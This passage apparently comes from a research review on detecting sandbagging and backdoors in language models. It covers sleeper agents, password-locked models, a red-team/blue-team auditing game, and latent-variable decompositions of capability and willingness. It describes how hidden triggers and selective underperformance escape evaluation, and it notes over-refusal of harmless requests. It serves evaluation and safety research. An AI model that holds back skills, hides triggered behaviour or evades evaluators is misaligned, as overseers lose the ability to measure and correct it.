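*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) introduced language models with hidden triggers as test cases for safety methods. Its models concealed harmful behaviour, whereas those in the sandbagging literature conceal a skill. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the harmful behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they appeared safe while the hidden behaviour remained.

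In password-locked models, by contrast, training on a single correct solution was often enough to undo the lock. The difference probably lies in what the training covers. Correct answers without the password directly contradict a lock, but a backdoored model mostly gives such answers already when the trigger is absent, so training on them may leave its triggered behaviour unchanged. An evaluator who fine-tunes a backdoored model this way and sees no gain has learned little about how it behaves when triggered.

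MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2024 that simple probes, classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, can detect sleeper agents. These probes catch the change in behaviour as it happens, so they still need an input that contains the trigger.

### The chance of including a trigger

Suppose a trigger appears in a fraction f of all possible items, and an evaluator draws n items at random. The probability that at least one contains the trigger is

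1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Trigger frequency | 100 items | 500 items | 3,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 26% |

If a rare trigger appears in a fraction f of test items, the evaluator needs about 3/f items for a 95% chance of including it at least once. If the trigger is a string that never occurs in benchmarks, f is zero and a longer test doesn't help.

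Including the trigger in a test is also much easier than noticing its effect. Suppose a model normally scores 80% but fails every item that contains the trigger. On a 500-item test with five such items, it loses about four correct answers, and its score drops to 79.2%. The standard error of the score is 1.8 points, so the loss is too small to detect from the total score.

The five failures might still stand out if the evaluator sorted the items by the right feature. A model that normally passes 80% of items would fail all five by chance about one time in 3,000, so the failures are strong evidence if the evaluator chose the feature in advance. But an evaluator who searches through 200 features, each shared by five items, has about a 6% chance of finding such a pattern in an honest model.

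The formula also assumes that triggers are scattered at random, but they may be concentrated in one type of task. If the trigger occurs in only one of 20 task types and the evaluator tests five types, the chance of including it is 25%, however many items each type has. In that case, testing more types is better than adding items to the same ones.

### What a decomposition can report

A decomposition fitted to trigger-free answers should return the model's true capability θ and full willingness w. Both estimates are correct for the items tested, but willingness can depend on the situation, and these answers contain no information about w when the trigger is present. The analyst can report that the model used its capability under the tested conditions, but a good fit does not support the assumption that it would do so under other conditions.

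If a known fraction f of items contained the trigger, and the model failed all of those, its success rate would follow the earlier mixture formula with π = 1 − f and c = 0. A model with θ = 2 should pass about 98 of 100 easy items (a = 1, b = −2) without the trigger. If a tenth of the items contained the trigger, it would pass about 88, a clear difference. If one item in a hundred did, it would pass about 97, and an occasional formatting error would have the same effect.

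At the other extreme, the trigger could be something that appears in every test, such as the usual instruction on how to format an answer. The model would then hold back throughout the evaluation and perform normally in use. If it imitated a weaker model well, its test answers would be as uninformative as those of a password-locked model.

A decomposition has the most evidence to use when the test contains reasonable numbers of both triggered and untriggered items. The tests of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' prompted models fit this description. The triggered runs shifted θ slightly, so the trigger must have appeared in some of the items. The high detection rate for those runs is not evidence about tests that lack the trigger.

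### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues ran the most detailed blinded test of sandbagging detection, a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team built models, some of which concealed abilities, and the blue team had to identify the ones that did. A referee enforced the rules. The teams played a trial game with simple models and then a harder final game. Each game had five models, two of which concealed abilities. All four sandbagging models came from one base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, while the honest ones came from several others.

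The sandbaggers were password-locked, but the blue team faced much the same problem as an evaluator of a backdoored model. It didn't know which models held back, on which tasks, or what would make them stop. In the final game, a model called Cedar held back across many tasks by imitating a weaker model. Another, Oak, held back only on Intercode CTF, computer-security challenges in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden string.

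The blue team had the models' weights and could change any input. It could compare each suspect with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model it knew to be honest, but not with the other four suspects. The rules also forbade trying to identify the public model each suspect came from. To win, the team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every honest model, and support its accusations with evidence the referee found clear enough.

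In the trial game, after 40 person-hours, the team estimated the probability of sandbagging at 91% for one sandbagger and 49% for the other, and at 15%, 15% and 30% for the three honest models. By the game's thresholds, four of its five judgements were correct.

The final game had two phases. The team first had 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, then 80 person-hours with permission. The table shows the probability the team assigned to each model sandbagging.

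| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Held back on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Held back on Intercode CTF | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

One in five judgements was correct in the first phase, and two in five were correct in the second. At the end of the first phase, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed.

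Answering 50% for every model would have given a mean squared error of 0.25. The blue team's error was 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, compared with 0.08 in the trial game. The team's actual beliefs were probably more accurate than its answers. Taylor and colleagues suspect that it exaggerated its probabilities, because the rules rewarded answers above 90% or below 50%.

### Why the auditors were wrong

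In the first phase, the team relied mainly on prompts. It tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible passages and instructions to do badly, on the theory that an honest model would not improve when given irrelevant text. But some honest models improved as much as Cedar did, or more. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the honest reference model was a poor guide to what was normal.

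Reading transcripts produced similar mistakes. One automated analyst wrongly argued that Baobab was sandbagging, partly because it took the model's 49.9% accuracy for a deliberate attempt to look average.

The auditors' most instructive error was about Yew. The red team built Yew from the same small model that the blue team used as its honest reference, adding 300 layers that pass their input on unchanged. The two models compute the same answers, apart from failures caused by Yew's slowness. But Yew had 73 billion parameters, and the auditors expected a model of that size to do better, so in the first phase they gave it a higher probability of sandbagging than any other model. This mistake would not arise in a decomposition based only on answers, but an analyst who used model size to set a prior on θ could easily repeat it.

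The team's verdict on Oak in the first phase was right, but mostly for the wrong reason. The team gave a 92% probability that Oak held back on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, when it had not, and a 75% probability that it held back on Intercode CTF. Scoring only the verdict on each model would miss this error, so a test of a decomposition should also score the estimate of w for each task.

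The auditors' probes, which looked for signs of deception in the models' activations, did better than the auditors realised. They gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks. They also responded to double negatives, which the red team had trained Baobab and Oak to overuse. The auditors could see these false alarms but had no clean way to correct for them, and gave the probes little weight.

Right-or-wrong answers would probably not have revealed Cedar, even though it imitated a weaker model imperfectly. On BIG-Bench Hard, Cedar scored 75%, compared with 61% for the weaker model and 90% for Cedar with its password. On Intercode CTF, the corresponding scores were 31%, 21% and 58%. An honest model of intermediate strength could just as well have produced Cedar's scores. Its tic-tac-toe result was stranger, because it scored 59% and the weaker model scored 97%. But Maple scored only 5% on that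 task and Baobab 28%, close to the scores of the honest models they came from. A statistic that flagged Cedar for its tic-tac-toe score would probably have flagged them too.

### Skills revealed and skills taught

In the second phase, the auditors fine-tuned models on a single correct solution from the task under test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the auditors changed their verdict. They ran out of time to do the same for Oak on Intercode CTF. When the researchers did this after the game, Oak's score rose by 36 points, which the researchers believe would have persuaded the auditors.

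Honest models also improved. The table shows some of the results as percent accuracy, including those on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The last column shows the score of the model the red team started from.

| Model and task | Before | After one solution | With password | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard | 75 | 92 | 90 | 89 |
| Cedar, GPQA Diamond | 37 | 54 | 45 | 49 |
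| Oak, Intercode CTF | 28 | 64 | 41 | 56 |
| Baobab, GPQA Diamond | 55 | 65 | – | 42 |
| Baobab, tic-tac-toe | 28 | 98 | – | 18 |
| Reference model, BIG-Bench Hard | 61 | 71 | – | – |

Baobab improved at tic-tac-toe because the training taught it a winning game. The opponent always plays the same way, so a model can win every game by copying the moves in the solution. The ten-point gain on GPQA Diamond is harder to explain, because one solution contains very little science. The training may have improved how Baobab approached the questions or brought out knowledge that it had been using badly. A gain can therefore reveal a real capability even when nobody hid it.

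Part of each gain may also be luck. The team tested several stages of training and kept the one with the highest score. Intercode CTF had only 78 usable challenges, and one attempt at each gives a standard error of nearly six points. Picking the best of several noisy scores can add a few points even if the model hasn't changed.

This makes it unclear which score to use as the true score in the gap-recovered formula. Oak scored 41% with its password, but the model it came from scored 56%, and Oak itself reached 64% after training. If a decomposition estimated 50% from Oak's suppressed answers, its gap recovered would be 1.7 using the password score, which is a large overshoot. It would be 0.8 using the original model's score and 0.6 using Oak's score after training, which are both moderate undershoots.

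The password score is a lower bound on the model's capability, but it may be too low if the password doesn't fully undo the lock. The starting model's score may be too high if locking damaged the skill. A score after training may include new learning. A validation study should report how much of the gap is recovered using each of these scores as the reference. If a decomposition appears to succeed with only some of them, it has not clearly succeeded.

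An analyst can try to subtract the gain due to learning by training an honest control on the same solution. On BIG-Bench Hard, the honest starting model gained two points. Subtracting those from Cedar's 17-point gain gives an estimated capability of 90%, the same as its score with the password. But a real auditor would seldom have an honest version of the suspect model. The blue team had only the small reference model, which gained ten points, so its estimate would be 82%.

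Much of this difference comes from the percentage scale, because a model that already scores 90% has less room to improve than one that scores 61%. Subtracting the small model's gain in logits gives an estimate of 88%. This correction still assumes that both models learn the same amount from one solution, which nobody can check without knowing the answer.

Testing a model on tasks it was not trained on helps a little. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on Intercode CTF by 17 points, and a science question seems unlikely to teach computer security. However, the honest reference model also gained ten points on BIG-Bench Hard after training on a programming problem. Oak showed almost no gain on Intercode CTF after training on other tasks, even though it was holding back there. Using gains on other tasks as evidence of holding back can therefore wrongly flag an honest model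 and miss one that holds back selectively.

### After the labels are known

After the game, the researchers tried more methods, including noise injection, probes trained specifically on sandbagging, and *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activations down into features that people can try to interpret. Some results looked promising, but Taylor and colleagues caution that they are not strong evidence that the blue team could have won, because the analysts knew which models were sandbagging.

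The training results show how easily this knowledge can mislead. If we exclude tic-tac-toe and count a model as holding back on a task when its password raises its score by at least five points, all cases of holding back gained at least 17 points from training on one solution, and all other cases gained ten or less. A cutoff of 15 points would have separated the two groups perfectly. But the blue team had no reason to choose 15 in advance, and it continued to suspect Baobab after seeing a ten-point gain on GPQA Diamond. The cutoff would need to be tested on new models.

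The sparse autoencoder results call for similar caution. In Cedar and Oak, features related to errors and hedging were active, which seems to fit models that are concealing something. But in the honest starting model, the most active feature during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. An auditor who did not know which model this was might well have called that evidence of sandbagging.

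Ten models are also too few to estimate how often any method works. By the end of both games, the blue team had identified two of four sandbaggers and wrongly flagged two of six honest models. The 95% Wilson intervals are 15% to 85% for the detection rate and 10% to 70% for the false-positive rate. Even these intervals assume the models were a random sample, but the red team designed them to be difficult. Taylor and colleagues present the game as a way to discover how methods fail and do not offer detection rates.

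### A blinded test of a decomposition

The validation test for password-locked models already hides the password and the labels from the analyst. In a harder version, suggested by the auditing game, an opposing team would also choose the honest models and try to make them look unwilling. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also ran a blind audit, but they measured its false-positive rate on ordinary models not designed to cause false alarms.

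In a blinded test of a decomposition, the builders would supply locked, backdoored and honest models without revealing how many of each. The honest group should include weak models, models that garble their answer format, and models with uneven skills. For backdoored models, the builders would vary how many test items contain the trigger, from none to all. The resulting curve would show how often the trigger must appear before the decomposition detects anything. If no item contains the trigger, full willingness is the correct answer for the tested items, and a lower estimate is a false alarm.

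The analyst would submit estimates of θ and w for every model and task, with 95% intervals, and a probability that the model is holding back. If far fewer than 95% of the intervals contain the known values once the referee reveals the labels, the method is overconfident, even if its average error is small. The scoring rule for the probabilities should reward honest answers, as mean squared error does, so that the analyst has no reason to report 90% when they believe 70%.

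A decomposition is easier to test repeatedly than a human team. Auditors remember what they learned in the last game, so the same people can't repeat it blind, but a program with fixed settings can analyse any number of new models. To estimate a detection rate near 80% to within ten points, the builders would need about 60 sandbagging models, preferably from many different base models. That is a lot of training, but Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned 648 language models for a 2024 study of methods for detecting misaligned models.

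Taylor and colleagues have released the models from their game, so researchers could start by fitting decompositions to those. Because the labels are public, researchers can use these models to develop a method but no longer to test it blind. The same applies to any model whose label the analyst has seen, so an analyst who changes the formula or a cutoff after the labels are revealed needs to test the revised method on a new set of models.

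## Decompositions of ordinary models, where the true answer is unknown

No one has a password that unlocks hidden capabilities in an ordinary commercial model, or a builder's record of them. An analyst who wants to separate the model's capability from its willingness has only its answers and other models' answers to the same questions. Researchers have fitted latent-variable models to several large collections of such answers and repeatedly found that AI models differ along more than one dimension. Some of these dimensions look like a capability or a disposition to refuse.

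### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran their caution experiments on HarmBench alone, but analysed all eight of their safety benchmarks together, using the 134 language models that had a valid score on every item. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark, which gave every language model eight values of θ. They then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying factors that would reproduce the correlations among those values.

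One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. A single factor fitted the correlations badly, and three fitted well by one common measure. Other measures favoured two, so the researchers are confident only that there are at least two factors. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

| Benchmark | Factor | Meant to test | Scored by |
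|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusal strictness | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusal strictness | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model |
| AHB | Refusal strictness | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Refusal strictness (reversed) | Answering harmless requests | Language model |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Truthful answers | Text-similarity score |
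| Do-Not-Answer | Truthfulness | Refusing harmful requests | Text classifier |
| AdvBench | Contextual harm | Refusing harmful requests | Phrase matching |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Harm that depends on context | Phrase matching |

Models' scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89. Scores on both correlate negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of harmless requests that look harmful. So models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A developer could raise a model's average score on these benchmarks by making it refuse indiscriminately.

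A tendency to refuse is a form of low willingness, so refusal strictness is the closest thing to w in this analysis. But none of the three factors represents the skill that a refusal hides. Two models that refuse every question about chemical weapons get the same score on those questions, even if one is much better at chemistry. The factors also describe only differences between models, so if all 134 models scored below their ability to the same degree, no factor would show it.

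### Willingness or scoring method

The factors may instead reflect how the benchmarks are scored, since those with similar scoring methods (last column of the table) group together. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test refusal of harmful requests, but Do-Not-Answer groups with TruthfulQA, while AdvBench groups with Health-ORSC, the only other benchmark scored by phrase matching. A random split of the eight benchmarks into groups of four, two and two would match the scoring methods about once in 210 tries. That figure overstates the evidence because it counts a text classifier and a similarity score as one method, a choice that is easy to make after seeing the factors.

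Scoring could produce a factor. A phrase matcher credits particular wordings, so a model that declines in unusual words could lose marks on both benchmarks that use one. Hardy and colleagues found a related problem on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Answers to some items remained correlated after the analysis accounted for the factors. This leftover correlation, called *local dependence*, can come from a shared format, and an exploratory analysis may turn it into an extra factor.

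This explanation works less well for refusal strictness. If the judging model gave some language models higher scores because of their style, their scores on HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard would rise together, but those scores move in opposite directions. To produce this pattern, the judge would have to misclassify answers as refusals more often for some models than for others. A real difference in how readily models refuse is a simpler explanation. For the other two factors, scoring remains a serious alternative explanation, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their factor names summarise the pattern of loadings and are not necessarily validated constructs.

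Freiesleben compares three accounts of validity that could be used to judge such a decomposition. On the causal account, a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and causes the differences in scores. On the inferential account, validity depends on whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the scores. Freiesleben prefers the nomological account, on which a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other constructs and to observations.

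If this last account is right, willingness to answer harmful-looking requests should fall when a prompt demands caution, as it did in the HarmBench experiments. It should also extend to harmless requests that look harmful, as the OR-Bench-Hard correlations suggest. And it should be largely separate from reasoning skill, though we can't test this with safety benchmarks alone.

### Reasoning and safety as separate dimensions

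*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI laboratory Ai2, fitted a multidimensional version of IRT to the answers of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions. The questions came from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, but the analysis did not use these labels. It found two dominant dimensions, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety. The same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

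Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had a correlation of 0.97 with general reasoning. HarmBench scores had a correlation of −0.90 with safety. The correlations for the other jailbreak benchmarks are also negative, presumably because the direction of a latent dimension is arbitrary. HarmBench scores also had a correlation of 0.32 with general reasoning, so refusal of harmful requests is not fully independent of reasoning skill, but reasoning accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in these scores.

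This analysis comes closest to separating θ from w among the analyses of ordinary models discussed here, but its two dimensions come mostly from different questions. If a model held back on MMLU-Pro, its wrong answers would lower its general reasoning estimate and leave its safety estimate almost unchanged. The safety dimension reflects willingness to answer harmful requests, which could be unrelated to whether a model uses its full skill on a mathematics test.

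The results also show that a lack of capability can look like a bad disposition. BBQ is a test of social bias that many evaluators count as a safety benchmark, but its scores correlated strongly with general reasoning (0.85) and almost not at all with safety. One question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, requires keeping track of who did what, so a model that loses track may seem prejudiced against old people.

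### When ignorance counts as safe

WMDP tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. In Ai2's analysis, a model scores higher if it refuses or fails to provide that knowledge. The scores correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning and did not correlate significantly with safety. The models' WMDP scores therefore seem to differ mainly because of what the models know and how well they reason, and hardly at all because of how readily they refuse.

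Across the 100 models as a group, general reasoning accounts for about 79% of the variance in WMDP scores, so a single model's score can still differ considerably from what its general reasoning predicts. If one model knew the answers and withheld them, the correlation would barely change, and the model would appear not to know them.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* estimates a single "safety ability" for each of 29 models from their answers to 1,273 WMDP biology questions, counting correct answers as unsafe. This estimate doesn't separate models that never learned biology from models that know biology but give wrong answers. Both get a high safety ability, even though fine-tuning could quickly make the second kind dangerous.

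An evaluator can distinguish some of these cases by counting refusals separately from wrong answers and checking for scores below chance. But a model that aims for 25% on four-option questions looks the same as one that guesses.

HarmBench has a similar problem. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined 81 models' answers to 398 HarmBench items. It fitted three correlated factors, for direct harmful requests, requests with a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The direct and contextual factors correlated at 0.79. The copyright factor correlated less strongly with them, at 0.45 and 0.60.

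Their explanation is that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training. A model that never learned a song's lyrics passes the item without refusing anything. An analyst who reads the overall HarmBench θ as caution would therefore credit a model with caution when it has only memorised less. Ai2 also found that the copyright items were much less aligned with safety than the rest of HarmBench.

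The same items can also work differently for different developers' models. When Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models on overall refusal, their main test flagged 13 items on which the two groups still differed. When they matched the models on separate scores for the three kinds of request, only one flag remained. The overall score may have mixed several dispositions together, but the separate scores may also have absorbed real differences between the developers. Either way, a decomposition that used one overall score could misclassify the effects of a developer's training choices as unusual behaviour by an individual model.

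### What held-out prediction can show

When the true answer is unknown, researchers often check a latent-variable model by hiding some of the data and predicting it. Stewart and colleagues hid 20% of the HarmBench answers, fitted their models to the rest, and repeated this five times. They measured the error by *log-loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the fitted model gave to the actual answer, so lower values are better.

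| Fitted model | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|
| One dimension (best version) | 0.322 |
| Two to ten dimensions, not named in advance | 0.282–0.287 |
| Three dimensions, by kind of request | 0.258 |
| Seven dimensions, by topic of harm | 0.255 |

The improvement from 0.322 to 0.258 means that the typical probability given to the actual answer rose from about 0.72 to 0.77. This is good evidence that one dimension is too few for these data. But the models in the last two rows have different dimensions. One groups the items by how the request is made, and the other by topics such as cybercrime and misinformation. They predict almost equally well, so predictive accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer either account of the dimensions.

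The fitting procedure can also cause bad predictions. The ordinary one-dimensional two-parameter model had a log-loss of 0.470, while a simpler version with equal discriminations had a log-loss of 0.330. The simpler version is a special case of the other, so the fit at 0.470 had evidently gone wrong. Stewart and colleagues avoided an unfair comparison by using a better one-dimensional model, which adds a minimum success rate for each item.

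Ai2 reports that BenchMIRT predicted held-out answers correctly 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that assumed a model would do as well on each question as on the benchmark overall. That method ignores question difficulty, so an ordinary one-dimensional IRT model would probably beat it too. The nine-point gain is therefore weak evidence for two dimensions. For ranking models by their performance on held-out questions, the plain average did slightly better than BenchMIRT.

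Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a stricter check, in which they hid all the answers of some models. Adding a second dimension improved their predictions substantially, a third added about half as much improvement as the second, and a fourth added only a little. This supports their conclusion that there are at least two dimensions.

None of these checks tests the split between capability and willingness. Under the additive formula, low willingness and low capability predict the same success rate for model B on every new question, so hiding more questions can't distinguish them.

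A more informative test would withhold the results of one condition from the analyst, who would estimate θ and w from ordinary answers and then predict the model's score after fine-tuning or under different incentives. With completely successful elicitation, model B should score 80% if its willingness was low and still 30% if its capability was low. However, a score that stays at 30% could mean either that capability is low or that the elicitation failed to overcome low willingness.

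### Model size and the general factor

Larger language models tend to do better than smaller ones on most tasks, and this shared advantage may wrongly appear as a general ability in a factor model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) proposes a *structured capabilities model* to deal with this problem, and fits it to the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

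The model first converts each score s into ln((s − c) / (1 − s)), where c is the score expected from guessing. A score halfway between guessing and perfection becomes 0. It then explains the converted scores by five capabilities, each of which depends on the logarithm of the number of parameters plus a residual:

capability = v × ln(parameters) + residual.

Here v measures how strongly a capability grows with size, and the residual allows two models of equal size to differ.

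An ordinary factor model of the raw scores found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the shared variance and rose with model size. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a proxy for size. But a version that converted the scores and left out size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor seems to have been broken up by the conversion, not the size variable. Adding size improved two measures that penalise complexity but made the overall fit slightly worse.

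Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time. He used the lowest 80% of scores on that task to learn how it related to the estimated capabilities, then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for *observational scaling laws*, an existing method that summarises benchmark scores by their principal components. The structured model did better on 12 of 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the average improvement came from one task, which involved working out a sequence of events in time.

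None of the five capabilities represents willingness. If models differed in how much they held back on every task, all their scores would rise or fall together, and this could look like a general ability in a factor model. A score below the level expected for a model's size doesn't show that the model is holding back either. Size explained only 12% to 52% of the variance on individual tasks, so honest models of the same size can score very differently. In the auditing game, the blue team mistook Yew, a small model padded to look large, for a model that was holding back.

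The leaderboard scores whichever answer letter the model assigns the highest probability, so refusals and badly formatted answers can't cause a low score. But a model trained to favor wrong letters would still get one.

### Causes of natural underperformance

Ordinary models score below their capability for several reasons, and a single estimate such as w = 0.8 could reflect any of them.

Refusal and over-caution are the easiest to find because refusals are visible in the answers. OR-Bench-Hard shows that models refuse some harmless requests, and a capability test that touches on chemistry or computer security could trigger the same refusals. One remedy is to rerun the test with a version of the model that refuses less.

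Ordinary prompts sometimes fail to bring out a skill, which may explain part of the ten points that the honest reference model in the auditing game gained on BIG-Bench Hard after training on one solution. Scores also depend on wording. Kearns cites studies in which changing only the names in an arithmetic problem shifted scores considerably.

A third group of causes is low effort, cut-off answers and scoring failures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues limited each response to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). That is ample for a refusal, but on a hard mathematics test it could cut off a model before it reached its answer. They also left 35 models out of the factor analysis because a judge had failed to return a valid score for at least one response. When they sent the same questions to the same services again, the scores changed on a median of 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of TruthfulQA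 items, so an isolated failure is poor evidence of a disposition when scoring is this unstable.

Deliberate underperformance by a model that recognises a test is the hardest cause to establish. The model's wrong answers may not differ from honest mistakes, as password-locked models show. An evaluator could ask the same questions with and without a statement in the prompt that a high score will lead to retraining. A lower score with the statement would be evidence of deliberate underperformance if other equally long and distracting changes to the prompt did not lower the score.

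The evaluator should also report every run separately. Suppose a model normally scores 80% on 100 questions but drops to 30% in one run out of fifty. This lowers its average by only one point, which is easy to miss, but the low run would be obvious because it is more than twelve standard errors below the normal score. The evaluator needs about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such run.

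### Lower bounds from stronger elicitation

Evaluators of ordinary models can partly make up for the missing true score by testing the same model again with stronger elicitation or more reasoning. A higher score shows that the model can perform at least that well, but another method might raise the score further.

Suppose four successive versions of an evaluation give scores of 48%, 50%, 51% and 51%, which appear to be approaching a limit. A password-locked model could produce the same scores if all four versions used similar prompts, and then score 80% when given the password or a good demonstration. Agreement between versions is more convincing when they use very different methods.

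Stronger elicitation can therefore show that a decomposition's estimate of capability is too low, but not that it is too high. If an analyst estimates from the original answers that a model would score 50% with full effort, and elicitation later raises its score to 65%, the estimate was too low. If elicitation reaches only 45%, the estimate could still be right. An analyst who predicted 100% for every model would never be proved wrong this way, although the weak controls in tests on constructed models would reveal the error.

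Even the lower bound can be too high. If a model's true success rate is 30% under each of ten prompts, and chance errors on a 100-question test are independent, the best of the ten scores will be about 37% on average. The evaluator can avoid this bias by using one set of questions to choose the prompt and another to measure the score. A gain from fine-tuning may also include new learning, and a model behind an online service may have changed between tests.

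The definition of θ also has to specify how much reasoning the model can use. Suppose a model scores 40% when it answers immediately and 70% when it writes out several pages of reasoning. If θ means what the model can do with as much reasoning as it needs, 70% is a lower bound on its score and 40% reflects a restriction imposed by the test. If θ means what the model can do in a single short answer, the 70% measures a different capability and places no bound on this one. An analyst has to fix the length of reasoning, the tools and the number of attempts before comparing scores. Otherwise, the decomposition may attribute to willingness a difference caused by the test's limits.

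## Whether success on constructed models carries over to natural underperformance

Suppose a decomposition has passed the tests on constructed models, recovering 90% of the gap on new locked models without overstating the capability of weak ones. An analyst then applies it to an ordinary commercial model that scores 30% in mathematics, and it estimates that the model could score 80%. Anyone who believes this estimate is inferring that a method that recovers capability researchers hid on purpose will also work when the underperformance arose naturally.

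The conclusion doesn't follow without another premise, that capability and willingness produce answers in the same way in both kinds of model.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists call this premise *measurement invariance*. A test is invariant across two groups if test takers with the same latent values have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to:

P(answers | θ, w, group) = P(answers | θ, w).

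Here the groups are constructed models and naturally underperforming ones. They can differ in average capability, average willingness and even internal workings. For example, a password lock and a habit of over-caution could work quite differently inside a model and still relate θ and w to the answers in the same way.

The earlier chemistry example shows what happens when the premise fails. The formula was logit P = a(θ − b) + dw, with a = 1 and b = 0. Suppose researchers calibrate it on models that hold back only on hazardous questions, so harmless questions get d = 0 and hazardous ones d = 1. They then apply it to four models:

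| Model | Harmless | Hazardous | Estimated θ | Estimated w | True θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back on hazardous questions only | 80% | 30% | 1.39 | −2.24 | 1.39 |
| Holds back equally on everything | 30% | 30% | −0.85 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Holds back a little on harmless questions, more on hazardous ones | 60% | 30% | 0.39 | −1.24 | 1.39 |
| Weak but fully willing | 30% | 30% | −0.85 | 0 | −0.85 |

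The estimate is exact for the first model, so a validation study that used only selective underperformance would report a gap recovered of 1. For the second model, the gap recovered is zero. For the third, the method predicts a score of 60% on hazardous questions with full effort, which recovers 0.6 of the gap on those questions. The formula fits all four models perfectly, so these errors can't be detected from the models' answers. They come from assuming that d = 0 for the harmless questions, which was true of the calibration models but not of the second and third models.

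A method for detecting underperformance can fail in the same way. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* compares models partly by whether they underperform on hard security vulnerabilities but not on easy ones. Suppose a model with θ = 2 does this on the earlier test, which has 100 items at each of the difficulties −2, 0 and 2. It answers the easy and middle items normally and fails every hard one, so it passes about 98 easy items, 88 middle items and no hard ones.

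Ordinary IRT gives this model θ = 0.8, which predicts scores of about 94, 69 and 23 on the easy, medium and hard items. Its person-fit statistic l_z is about +6, because it passes more easy items and fewer hard ones than an honest model with the same θ would. An auditor who flags only low values of l_z, which worked well for selective caution, would miss this model because a high l_z looks like a good fit.

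In human testing, researchers can check for invariance by giving the same test to both groups and comparing how the items behave. Comparing constructed models with natural cases directly is harder because it requires natural cases with known θ and w, and researchers who had those would have little need for constructed models. Researchers can still check whether invariance holds between different kinds of constructed model.

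### How locked models may differ from natural cases

Greenblatt and colleagues, who build these models, point out that a password lock can be a simple rule, whereas natural causes of underperformance may depend on the context in much more complicated ways. In a decomposition, w might then vary between items for reasons the analyst hasn't thought of.

Hidden skills may also be less salient in natural cases. The researchers trained the strong behaviour before hiding it, so it may still be easier to elicit than a natural hidden skill, even when it is very unlikely to appear without the password. If so, these tests would make fine-tuning look more effective than it is on natural cases.

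Reinforcement learning has a related problem, because it can reward good answers only if the model sometimes produces them. In the locked models, the weak behaviour came from a small model trained to imitate the strong one, so they usually produced some good answers to reward. A model that underperforms naturally might never explore enough to produce any.

Experiments on locked models also test only for skills that some prompt could bring out. An evaluator may want to know what a model could do with new tools or further training, and success on locked models isn't evidence about that. The experiments don't cover models that a developer has deliberately made resistant to fine-tuning either.

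Greenblatt and colleagues tested one possible difference between constructed and natural underperformance. Fine-tuning often makes superficial changes that are easy to undo, so a capability hidden by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to recover. They trained small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply sequences of simple functions to four numbers. In the weak behaviour, the models treated 16 of the 32 functions as if they left the numbers unchanged. Some models learned the full task first and were then fine-tuned to add the lock, while others learned the locked behaviour from the start.

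The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data as the fine-tuned ones to unlock to the same extent, though a fairly small number of demonstrations still unlocked them eventually. This suggests that fine-tuned locks are somewhat too easy to remove, but we can't tell from a toy task how large the difference would be in a commercial model.

Taylor and colleagues are more concerned about models that hold back because of their own goals. Their locked models learned directly when and how to underperform, without having to work it out. A model that reasons about its situation might adapt to attempts at elicitation. For example, it might perform well whenever it recognises that it is being trained and hold back elsewhere, or it might underperform so consistently that reinforcement learning has no successes to reward.

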